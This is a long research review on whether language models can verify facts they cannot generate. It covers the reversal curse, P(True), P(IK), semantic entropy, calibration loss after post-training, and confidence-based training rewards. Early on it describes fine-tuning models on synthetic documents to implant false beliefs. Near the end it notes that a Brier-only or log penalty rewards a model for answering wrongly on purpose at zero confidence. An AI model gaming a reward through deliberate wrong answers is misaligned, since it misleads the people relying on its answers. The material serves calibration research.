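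Training can also have the opposite effect, so that a model uses a new claim but rejects it when checking it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. For each false fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as true. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used this law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find what was false in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as the error. The check worked because the model had learned a lot of other physics that contradicted the claim.

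It usually failed on more plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Telling the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false only slightly reduced their agreement with the implanted claims. A claim about an obscure date or prize is more like the claim about concrete than the one about gravity, because the model knows little else that could expose a mistake.

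### The direction in which a model learned a fact

When a model checks a proposed answer, seeing the answer helps only if the model can use it to recall relevant facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model can learn a fact in one direction but not the other. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others put the name first.

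When a question gave the description, the largest model produced the right name 96.7% of the time if its training text had put the description before the name, but never if the name had come first. After name-first training, the right name was not detectably more probable than a random one across four model sizes with three training runs each, so scoring names by their probability after the description would not have helped.

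GPT-4 showed a similar but weaker pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, using the same kind of invented celebrities and adding multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of scores across six chat models when the question contains the description and the answer is a name. Scores for open questions measure word overlap with the right answer. For multiple-choice questions, guessing among the four options would give 25%.

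| Order in the training sentences | Producing the name | Picking the name from four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

In the first row, the models recognise names that they almost never produce. In the second row, they easily produce the right name but cannot pick it from a list, so a user would get a better answer by asking the question directly than by asking the model to choose among several names.

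Lin and colleagues explain both rows by the models' tendency to start from names. When told to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with one of the names offered. A model with name-first training can recall the description for each of the four names, because it learned the facts in that direction. For a model with description-first training, starting from a name does not help it recall the description. One such model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and picked him, although the composer in its training data was Uriah Hawthorne.

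What looks like recognition without recall in the first row may therefore be recall in the other direction. Verification will not always come before generation, because the order depends on how the training text presented the fact. In the Hoibalbali example, both the drug and the disease have names, so a model could start from either. This may be why Davidson and colleagues did not see the pattern in the second row.

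Whether a model learns a fact in only one direction also depends on how it is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on one reversed task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions.

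### Judging a fact without stating it

Allen-Zhu and Li tested more directly whether a model can use a stored fact without first writing it out. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, which included details such as birth date, university and field of study. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

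Models trained on one biography per person answered only 9.7% of plain factual questions correctly. When trained on five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences in a new order, they answered 96.6% correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li used the models trained on five biographies for their yes/no tests, so that a failure could not be due to the model not having learned the fact.

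In one test, models had to judge whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. They could state birth dates almost perfectly, yet after training on the yes/no answers for 10,000 people, they were right about other people only 76% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Models that learned to state the month before answering reached 94%. The difference was greater when models had to judge which of two people had studied the "luckier" subject, according to an arbitrary ranking of 100 subjects. After training on 50,000 people, accuracy was 54% when models answered immediately and over 99% when they stated the subjects first. Practice at stating the subjects did not help when the model had to answer immediately.

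GPT-4 had the same difficulty in 2023. In one test, it recalled people's birth dates correctly 99% of the time, but when asked to compare the dates of people born between 1900 and 1910 without writing them out, it was right only 52% of the time.

To answer these questions, such as whether a month is even, the model has to work something out from the stored fact, whereas a verification question, such as the one about Hoibalbali, only requires it to judge whether two names belong together. Allen-Zhu and Li's results therefore show that a model can store a fact and still fail at some judgments that depend on it, but not that it must recall a fact before it can recognise it. A model has to make this kind of judgment when it checks its own claim that someone won a prize against the person's date of birth, and it is likely to do better if it writes down the dates first.

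Davidson and colleagues told their models to reason before giving a verdict, which makes it harder to tell how the models could verify answers before they could produce them. A model that cannot name the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari might still recall which disease Hoibalbali treats, write it down and then accept the match. Testing the same questions with and without written reasoning would help to distinguish this from direct recognition.

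A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it when the question is worded differently. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a small model the capitals of invented countries using only plain statements. It completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time but the list entry "- Capital of X:" 0% of the time, and four times as much training did not help. A second model was first trained on other capitals in five formats, none of them this list format. After identical training on the new capitals, it completed 97.7% of the list entries correctly.

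Jang and colleagues also fixed the first model without retraining it. They replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from the successful wording, which raised accuracy on the list entries from 0% to 96.3%.

A generation score near zero can therefore mean that the model has not learned to answer in that format. Davidson and colleagues trained on statements and tested with questions, so the change in format could explain some of their gap. Their models had already learned to answer questions before the experiment, so the effect is probably smaller than in Jang and colleagues' model.

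### From invented facts to self-checks

Davidson and colleagues added their facts after the main training, in short sentences that each stated a whole fact. Models get most of their knowledge from messier text, where a fact may appear once, in passing. Davidson and colleagues conjecture that their clean sentences make the reported effects a conservative lower bound, but testing this would require models to learn the facts during their main training. They also used only single-hop facts, which link two things directly. A claim about where a prize's 2010 winner was born combines two facts, and a model could recognise each but fail to connect them.

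Their results appear to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who found essentially no gap between generation and verification on a set of real trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen those facts often enough for generation to catch up. A set that mixed well-learned facts with completely unknown ones could also show no gap. Both results could be right even for the same facts, because Song and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved when models filtered their own samples, while Davidson and colleagues tested planted statements.

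During the stage when a model is better at verifying new facts than at generating them, a self-check would have to pick out a few right answers from many wrong ones. If a model gave the right answer in 1% of its samples, it would need about 69 samples for an even chance of producing that answer at least once. A self-check that accepted every right answer and only 5% of the wrong ones would still accept about five wrong answers for each right one.

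## Asking models how likely their own answers are to be true

When most of a model's answers are wrong, a self-check is useful only if it sharply separates the right answers from the wrong ones. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how well models separate the two in their own sampled answers, rather than in statements supplied to them. Their two scores, P(True) and P(IK), are still the usual baselines.

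"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models answered questions from five tasks: TriviaQA, LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage), arithmetic, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Only TriviaQA depends mainly on recalled facts. A model can redo a sum, and a LAMBADA passage contains clues to its last word. Averages over the five tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well models can check facts from memory.

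### P(True)

The model first samples an answer at temperature 1. If it answers Hinton to the question about the 2010 award, the checking prompt looks like this:

```
Question: Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?
Proposed Answer: Geoffrey Hinton
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

P(True) is the probability that the next token is "(A)". If that probability is 0.3, sampling a verdict would mark the answer "Hinton" as true about three times in ten. Reading the probability directly avoids this randomness.

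The format worked well on answers written by people. Kadavath and colleagues took multiple-choice questions and asked separately whether the right option and a random wrong one were true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. When the researchers replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and the model chose that option too rarely.

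The models' own answers were harder to judge. The first prompt included six hand-written examples but none from the tests, so the researchers called it zero-shot. With this prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and close to 50% for typical answers. The largest model still gave right answers a noticeably higher P(True) than wrong ones.

Few-shot prompting with 20 graded examples from the same task largely corrected the calibration but improved AUROC much less. This fits the earlier point that graded examples can correct the level of the scores without improving how they rank answers.

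Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them helped more, with considerable improvement on the short-answer tasks and less on code and maths. In the example prompt, the model is asked who was the third president of the United States, sees the samples James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and has to judge whether Monroe is correct. The model can also see from the samples how often it gives each answer, so some of the gain may come from agreement among them rather than from better judgment of the proposed answer.

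Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that verification improves faster than generation as models grow. The growing difference doesn't establish that, because it depends on the base rate of right answers. The earlier checker, which accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, raises accuracy from 5% to about 10%, but from 40% to 57%. A larger model with the same checking ability could therefore show a larger gain just because it answers more questions correctly. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, also tended to rise with size, so checking did improve. It is much less clear that checking improved faster than answering, especially for trivia.

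### P(IK)

P(IK) is the predicted probability that a model will answer a question correctly, computed before the model answers. To compute it, Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer that takes as input the model's internal state at the end of the question.

To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each question and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so an output of 20/30 gave the lowest loss on that question. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the new layer.

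The table gives the AUROC for two versions of the 52-billion-parameter model, one trained only on TriviaQA and the other on the first four tasks in the table. Neither was trained on GSM8K. AUROC here measures how well the score separates questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of its samples from the rest.

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
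| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On new trivia questions, the score was discriminating and well calibrated. It carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to LAMBADA, where the version trained on trivia gave nearly everything a low score.

A high AUROC could also mean that the model has learned which questions are hard for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using TriviaQA questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions it got right and 41% on those it got wrong. For the second model, the figures were 48% and 41%. The score therefore reflects only a little about the particular model.

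P(IK) is useful for deciding whether to answer at all, or whether to look something up. It doesn't help choose between Sugeno and Hinton as the answer, because both get the same score.

### Stating a confidence

Both scores require access to a model's probabilities or internal states, which companies often don't provide. A user can still ask the model for a percentage. Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI models from 2024 to answer SimpleQA questions with a best guess and a percentage confidence in it. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it throughout. The larger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were better calibrated than their smaller versions, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini.

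When o1-preview was asked each question 100 times, the share of responses that gave its most common answer roughly matched how often that answer was right. So although the model overstated its confidence when asked to state it, how often it repeated an answer was a fairly accurate measure of how likely that answer was to be right.

### Measuring agreement among answers

*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and others introduced in 2023, as a method that has a model respond to the same prompt several times and measures how much the responses differ, for example by the overlap in their words. Large differences suggest a hallucination. Despite its name, the method doesn't involve asking the model whether anything is true.

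Differences in wording are a poor guide, though, because "Sugeno" and "It was Michio Sugeno" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping answers by meaning. They sample ten answers to a question, and a language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) checks whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. Answers that imply each other go into one cluster. The probability of a cluster $c$ is the total probability of the word sequences $s$ in it, and semantic entropy measures how spread out the clusters are:

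$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x).$$

If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster can replace $P(c \mid x)$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version worked about as well. With five samples and natural logarithms, the discrete version gives these values for the Rosenblatt question.

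| Five sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Sugeno five times, in different words | 0 |
| Sugeno three times, Hinton twice | 0.67 |
| Five different people | 1.61 |
| Hinton five times | 0 |

The semantic entropy in the second row is $-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4$. If the five phrasings in the first row were all different and counted equally, an entropy computed over exact wordings would be 1.61 there too. Like P(IK), semantic entropy is a score for the question, so its value in the second row is the same whether the model's final answer is Sugeno or Hinton.

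Farquhar and colleagues compared methods on five question sets, using six chat models from 2023 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question they graded one answer sampled at low temperature. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings, and 0.687 for a simplified version of P(IK).

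P(True) worked worse on these models than counting answers, even though its prompt included the list of sampled answers and up to 20 graded examples. The models' verdicts made poor use of the disagreement among those answers. If checking a fact were generally easier than recalling it, we would expect the opposite result. Farquhar and colleagues infer that models have more information about what they don't know than P(True) had suggested, but don't have access to it when asked.

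These results are not conclusive about P(True). It appeared to improve with model size, and none of the six models was as capable as the leading ones of the time. In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, and the researchers marked 150 claims in them as true or false. Discrete semantic entropy again had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking directly whether the claim was likely to be true. But when each method discarded the 20% of claims it scored as most doubtful, the claims that P(True) kept were slightly more accurate.

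### Errors that the model repeats

Checking for agreement between samples does not catch the case in the last row of the table, because a model that answers Hinton every time gets the same entropy as one that answers Sugeno every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets only what they call confabulations, which are arbitrary errors that change from sample to sample. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right protein variant once and a similar wrong one the next time. A misconception learned from the training data will not vary in this way.

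*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same as that answer. According to its main results, as relayed in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing.

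A score that low follows almost directly from the definition. Self-consistent errors are defined as those that hardly vary, while some right answers do vary, so the errors look slightly more reliable than the right answers. More importantly, these errors did not become rarer in larger models, and in some cases became more common.

How well agreement between samples indicates a correct answer depends on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, with five samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58, while classifiers that used the models' internal states scored between 0.77 and 0.92. Agreement can also be misleading on harder questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors,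 and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites a 2026 study by Ding that used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In that study, GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed.

P(True) could in principle catch an error the model repeats, because the score for "Hinton" can be low even if the model always gives that answer. But this again requires stored information that the model didn't use when answering, and it may have no such information about an obscure prize.

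### How post-training changes confidence

Most people use models that have been through post-training, in which developers train a base model further to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. Post-training seems to be the main reason sampled answers become overconfident.

The clearest evidence comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, using four question sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained versions were not, usually because they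 were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument by Kalai and colleagues that pretraining should remove any miscalibration that a simple adjustment could fix. For example, if a base model gives its top answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, the adjustment would shift some probability to other answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this kind of calibration holds exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They assume, plausibly, that training finds all the easy adjustments.

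To make the adjustment, the model must know before it starts writing that it has a 70% chance of answering correctly. It can realistically do this for a short factual question, but less so for a maths problem with many steps, and base models lost their calibration on maths when they reasoned step by step. Surprisingly, they became underconfident. The most common final answer was nearly always right, but many individual attempts reached a different one.

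For factual questions, the result means that a base model's answers vary from sample to sample when it hasn't learned the right one. Semantic entropy depends on this variation. If a perfectly calibrated model gave the same answer in every sample, that answer would nearly always be right. This holds only on average over the questions tested, so the model could still repeat the same wrong answer on many questions in a set chosen for common misconceptions.

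Post-training can make a model less well calibrated because its goal often differs from that of pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a model from 2023: the base model, a version fine-tuned to imitate example responses, and a version that was also trained to favor preferred responses over rejected ones. The first two, which were trained with the same loss, were better calibrated than the third. The last training step rewards the model for producing the better response, but not for giving it an accurate probability.

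*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 (2023) and found that the chat model's answers depended more on how the question was phrased. Adding paraphrases did little to improve the base model's calibration because that model was already well calibrated on each single wording. A chat model can therefore give consistent answers to one wording but a different answer when the question is reworded. A test that measures agreement by repeating a single prompt would miss this inconsistency.

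Some of the damage to calibration is superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model tuned on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated on their tests, but raising the temperature of its probabilities to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. With two options, this change lowers a confidence of 95% to about 76%. It doesn't alter which of two such scores is higher, so the fix worked because the information was still there in exaggerated form. The researchers warn that more intensive training could distort confidence in ways that a temperature change can't undo, and current models are trained far more intensively than models were in 2022.

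### Confidence in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards certain results, such as correct answers. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four of these models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (December 2024), DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini (both January 2025), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). None had internet access.

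All four models answered less than 40% of SimpleQA questions correctly, yet they typically stated confidence above 85% on the harder question sets, including when they were wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated overall, and Gemini was the worst.

The same models looked well calibrated on easier question sets, but so would a model that always stated 90% confidence and got about 90% of the questions right. Across the five question sets, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −1 for Gemini, which is what always stating 90% would produce, and −0.69 for Claude.

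Mei and colleagues varied how much Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where reasoning can't supply a missing fact, accuracy rose only slightly while calibration error rose much more. On questions the models got wrong at every effort level, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

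The researchers also gave the question, answer and reasoning to a fresh session of the same model and asked how confident it was in the answer. A neutral request slightly worsened calibration on SimpleQA. Asking the model to look for flaws in the reasoning improved calibration considerably for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini but made Claude more overconfident.

This improvement is hard to interpret because Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not AUROC. A critical prompt that lowered every score from 90% to 70% would reduce calibration error on a hard question set without making the model better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

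Other studies disagree about whether reasoning hurts calibration. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) cites work by Yoon and others that found that models trained to reason are better calibrated. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning models and instruction-tuned ones on three sets of short questions, including TriviaQA, and suggests that such questions require little reasoning. These results are compatible with those of Mei and colleagues, who varied the amount of reasoning within a model and found that more reasoning harmed calibration mainly where it did not raise accuracy.

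Reasoning may also weaken the alternative of sampling several answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. It also cites a study by Fu and others in which writing out a chain of thought raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

The commercial models in these tests are several generations behind those of late 2026, and newer benchmarks don't supply the missing results. Haas and colleagues, for example, report how often models are right on *SimpleQA Verified*, both overall and when they attempt an answer, but not how confident the models are. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, led on both measures. Accuracy on attempted questions partly reflects self-knowledge, because a model can raise it by declining questions it would get wrong, but it also rises when a model knows more.

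### Training with calibration rewards

If rewarding only correct answers makes models overconfident, developers could reward accurate confidence too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence $q$ with its answer, and subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

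$$R = a - (q - a)^2.$$

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

When a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. In general, if the chance is $p$ and the model states $q$, the average reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

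This second property is easy to lose. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, the safest strategy would be to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows this happening. Qwen 2.5 3B, a 2024 model, trained on the Brier score alone and ended up with zero accuracy and a calibration error of only half a percentage point on medium-difficulty questions.

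*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why a logarithmic penalty can have the same flaw even when combined with a reward for correctness. The honest answer with 60% confidence would earn 0.6 minus an average penalty of 0.67, while a deliberate mistake could earn zero, which is more. Honest answers remain worthwhile under the Brier penalty because it can't exceed 1.

Combined rewards avoid the collapse, but they can still lower accuracy while improving confidence scores. In the same experiments with Qwen, two rewards, Brier-1 and Brier-2, gave the following results.

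| Reward and difficulty | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-1, medium | 63% | 0.64 | 4.2 points |
| Brier-2, medium | 53% | 0.77 | 1.6 points |
| Brier-1, hard | 42% | 0.67 | 9.0 points |
| Brier-2, hard | 23% | 0.88 | 5.8 points |

The version with the better confidence scores answered far fewer questions correctly. It may have given up on doubtful questions and given its answers very low confidence, which would make its errors easy to spot. The questions came from a modified version of HotpotQA, which usually supplies passages to read, so these figures illustrate the incentives better than they measure how well models judge their answers without a text to consult.

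Newer methods change what the model is rewarded for. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the correctness reward and the Brier penalty but also uses the confidence expressed during the reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards the model when agreement among its samples matches their correctness, without asking it to state a confidence. This targets the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses.

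A model that states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer can score misleadingly well on both calibration error and the Brier score, so *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) also reports AUROC.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after calibration training, a model stated low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong, and its reasoning accuracy did not fall. Based on the model's internal states, the paper concludes that a signal of uncertainty was already present before this training, which mainly improved how the model turned that signal into a stated number. If that is right, calibration training could help with a wrong guess that the model already represents as doubtful, but would do little for a falsehood it has learned as fact.

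## Tests in which models choose among their own answers

A confidence score can look good because it separates easy questions from hard ones, but that doesn't help a model choose among its own answers to a single question. For example, a model might answer the same question with "Sugeno" twice and "Hinton" once, then have to pick one. Any wrong answer in the set was likely enough under the model to be generated, which usually makes this test harder than rejecting planted falsehoods.

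### Picking one of four answers

Jiang and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind. Each model answered every question four times at temperature 0.7, then received its four answers and returned the number of the one it judged best. The fairly low temperature kept out improbable answers, so few of the wrong candidates were obviously wrong. The researchers measured the gain from selection as DG-DIFF, the discrimination score minus the generation score.

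Both scores use the same four answers, so the model cannot gain by having better candidates in one phase than in the other.

The study tested 14 models, from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 to GPT-4-turbo, on four tasks: GSM8K, TruthfulQA, MT-Bench (which tests how well models follow instructions) and TriviaQA (which depends most on recalled facts). Jiang and colleagues report that in 54 of 56 comparisons, a model's choice among its own answers was not significantly better than a random pick. They ran only 55 comparisons, leaving out GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench because GPT-4 grades that task and they didn't want a model graded by its own family. Both exceptions were on TriviaQA, where six of the models scored as follows.

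| Model | Random answer right | Chosen answer right | DG-DIFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 37.1% | 20.2% | −16.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 45.2% | 46.6% | +1.4 |
| Llama-2 70B | 53.2% | 56.4% | +3.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 58.8% | 55.4% | −3.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.1% | 69.2% | +2.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 79.9% | 80.1% | +0.2 |

Trouble with the reply format explains some of Llama-2 7B's 17-point fall. In 25.8% of cases the model didn't reply with a valid choice, and the researchers gave it the grade of its worst candidate answer. If those questions were about as hard as the rest, this rule could account for up to 10 of the 17 points. When the researchers asked the model to write out its chosen answer instead of a number, its score rose to 29.3%, even though slightly more replies were invalid. Llama-2 7B also accounts for the negative average on TriviaQA, which is −1.0 points over all 14 models and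 +0.2 without it.

The count of 54 out of 56 also needs care, because a gain can be real without being statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at questions where the random answer and the chosen one get different grades. They list 17,944 TriviaQA questions. With that many, Llama-2 13B's gain of 1.4 points would be significant even if the two grades had differed on every question, yet the paper reports a p-value of 0.07. The p-values probably come from fewer questions or a different calculation. The sizes of the gains are a better guide, and they are small, ranging from −3.4 to +3.2 points on TriviaQA when Llama-2 7B is excluded.

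Better prompts made little difference. When the researchers doubled or tripled the number of worked examples in the choosing prompt for the three Llama-2 chat models, or added written explanations to the examples, DG-DIFF on TriviaQA stayed between −1.8 and +0.2. Tuning models to follow instructions didn't reliably help either. The base version of Llama-2 70B gained 3.2 points, while the chat version lost 1.6. Larger models tended to choose better, and the strongest had small gains on nearly every task.

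The paper doesn't report how often a perfect judge would have been right, which makes the small gains hard to interpret. GPT-4-turbo may have gained only 0.2 points because it judged its answers badly, or because its four answers nearly always agreed, leaving almost nothing to choose between.

### Easy and hard wrong answers

Jiang and colleagues then made the choice easier. On TriviaQA, they replaced each wrong candidate with the right answer to a different question, so a model asked for a prize winner might have to choose between Michio Sugeno and a river. The chosen answers were now right far more often than randomly picked ones, since a model can rule out a river just from the fact that the question asks for a person. On GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100, and every model they tested improved there too.

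A model can learn to pick the right option without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this, and it chose correctly 83% of the time on a version of TruthfulQA. A model that passes a test with human-written wrong options may therefore be relying on patterns in how people write them.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about scientific prizes, four times each. All four answers are right on 40 questions, all four are wrong on another 40, and two are right and two wrong on the remaining 20. Choosing one of the four answers at random would get 50 questions right on average, and a perfect judge would get 60 right.

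Suppose the model has stored each winner's field of research and, when checking answers, accepts anyone from that field. An experimenter tests it on 100 true statements and 100 false ones that name a researcher from a different field. It accepts all the true statements and rejects 95 of the false ones (the other five name people who worked in both fields), so its balanced accuracy is 97.5%. But the model used the same knowledge to generate its answers, so its wrong answers all name people from the right field. It therefore accepts every candidate on the 20 mixed questions and has to pick at random.

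| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Judging planted falsehoods | 97.5% balanced accuracy |
| Random pick from own samples | 50 of 100 right |
| Checker's pick from own samples | 50 of 100 right |
| Perfect judge's pick | 60 of 100 right |

If the checker has slight knowledge of the winners' names, enough to pick a right answer on 12 of the 20 mixed questions instead of 10, its selection gain is 2 points, about what GPT-3.5-turbo achieved on TriviaQA. A model with a modest but real ability to judge answers can show a gain this small because the other 80 of the 100 questions cannot contribute to it.

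Some tests pair a model's real mistake with a right answer that the experimenter supplies. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write and answer questions as people in particular settings between 1831 and 1930 might have done. They then had each model choose between each of its low-scoring answers and a genuine answer from the period. Every reasoning model they tested preferred the genuine answer, with accuracies from 71% to 84%, where guessing gives 50%.

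Underwood and colleagues note that this conflicts with findings from around 2024, and suggest that reasoning models may have changed the balance between generating and judging. They also say that imitations of historical writing may be unusually easy to criticise, which seems likely to explain much of the conflict. Their style tests easily distinguish most model-written prose from authentic text, so a model could often choose correctly by spotting the modern imitation. A model choosing between two candidate names for a prize winner has no such clue. The authentic text also comes from outside the model, whereas a model choosing among its own samples may have no correct answer to choose.

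### Is autoregressive training to blame?

Most current language models learn by predicting each token from the ones before it (autoregressive training). Jiang and colleagues suspected that this might explain their results, because it resembles generating an answer more than judging one. They repeated the experiment with Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion), which learned largely by restoring missing pieces of text.

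Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2 both chose well on factual questions. On TriviaQA, Flan-T5-XXL rose from 28.7% to 34.5% and Flan-UL2 from 52.7% to 56.9%. On TruthfulQA, they gained 6.0 and 4.8 points, respectively. The gains on both question sets were statistically significant. On GSM8K, they gained only 1.3 and 0.5 points, similar to the gains of the autoregressive models.

This is weak evidence about the training objective because it comes from only two Flan models. Jiang and colleagues warn that these models also differ from the others in their training data and in having most of the input text available during pretraining. The particular instruction-tuning mixture used for the Flan models could also matter, since such data often includes classification tasks that resemble the choosing test, although tuning in general did little for the autoregressive models.

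The choice of baseline may also matter. Models sampled at the same temperature can differ in how much their answers vary. If the Flan models spread their probability over more answers, their random samples would be worse, and they could gain more just by picking their most likely answer. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the models' choices with a majority vote, which would have tested this.

Llama-2 70B fits the hypothesis least well. It is autoregressive and started from nearly the same TriviaQA accuracy as Flan-UL2 (53.2% against 52.7%), yet it gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.2 for Flan-UL2. Autoregressive training evidently doesn't prevent a model from choosing a little better than chance, but the experiment can't establish whether such training makes choosing harder.

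### Filtering 128 samples

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from a model, had the same model judge each answer once, and kept the ones it judged favorably. Their main experiments used base models, since developers may already have trained tuned models on the models' own filtered answers.

Suppose a share $a(x)$ of the samples for question $x$ is right, and a share $a'(x)$ of the samples that survive the filter. For right-or-wrong questions, their two measures are

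$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[a'(x) - a(x)\right], \qquad \text{relative gap} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{a'(x) - a(x)}{1 - a(x)}\right].$$

The relative gap is the share of errors that filtering removes, averaged across questions. If filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 75% on one question and from 90% to 95% on another, it removes half of the errors on each. The gap is 15 points, the average of 25 and 5, and the relative gap is 50%. Song and colleagues introduced this measure because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle.

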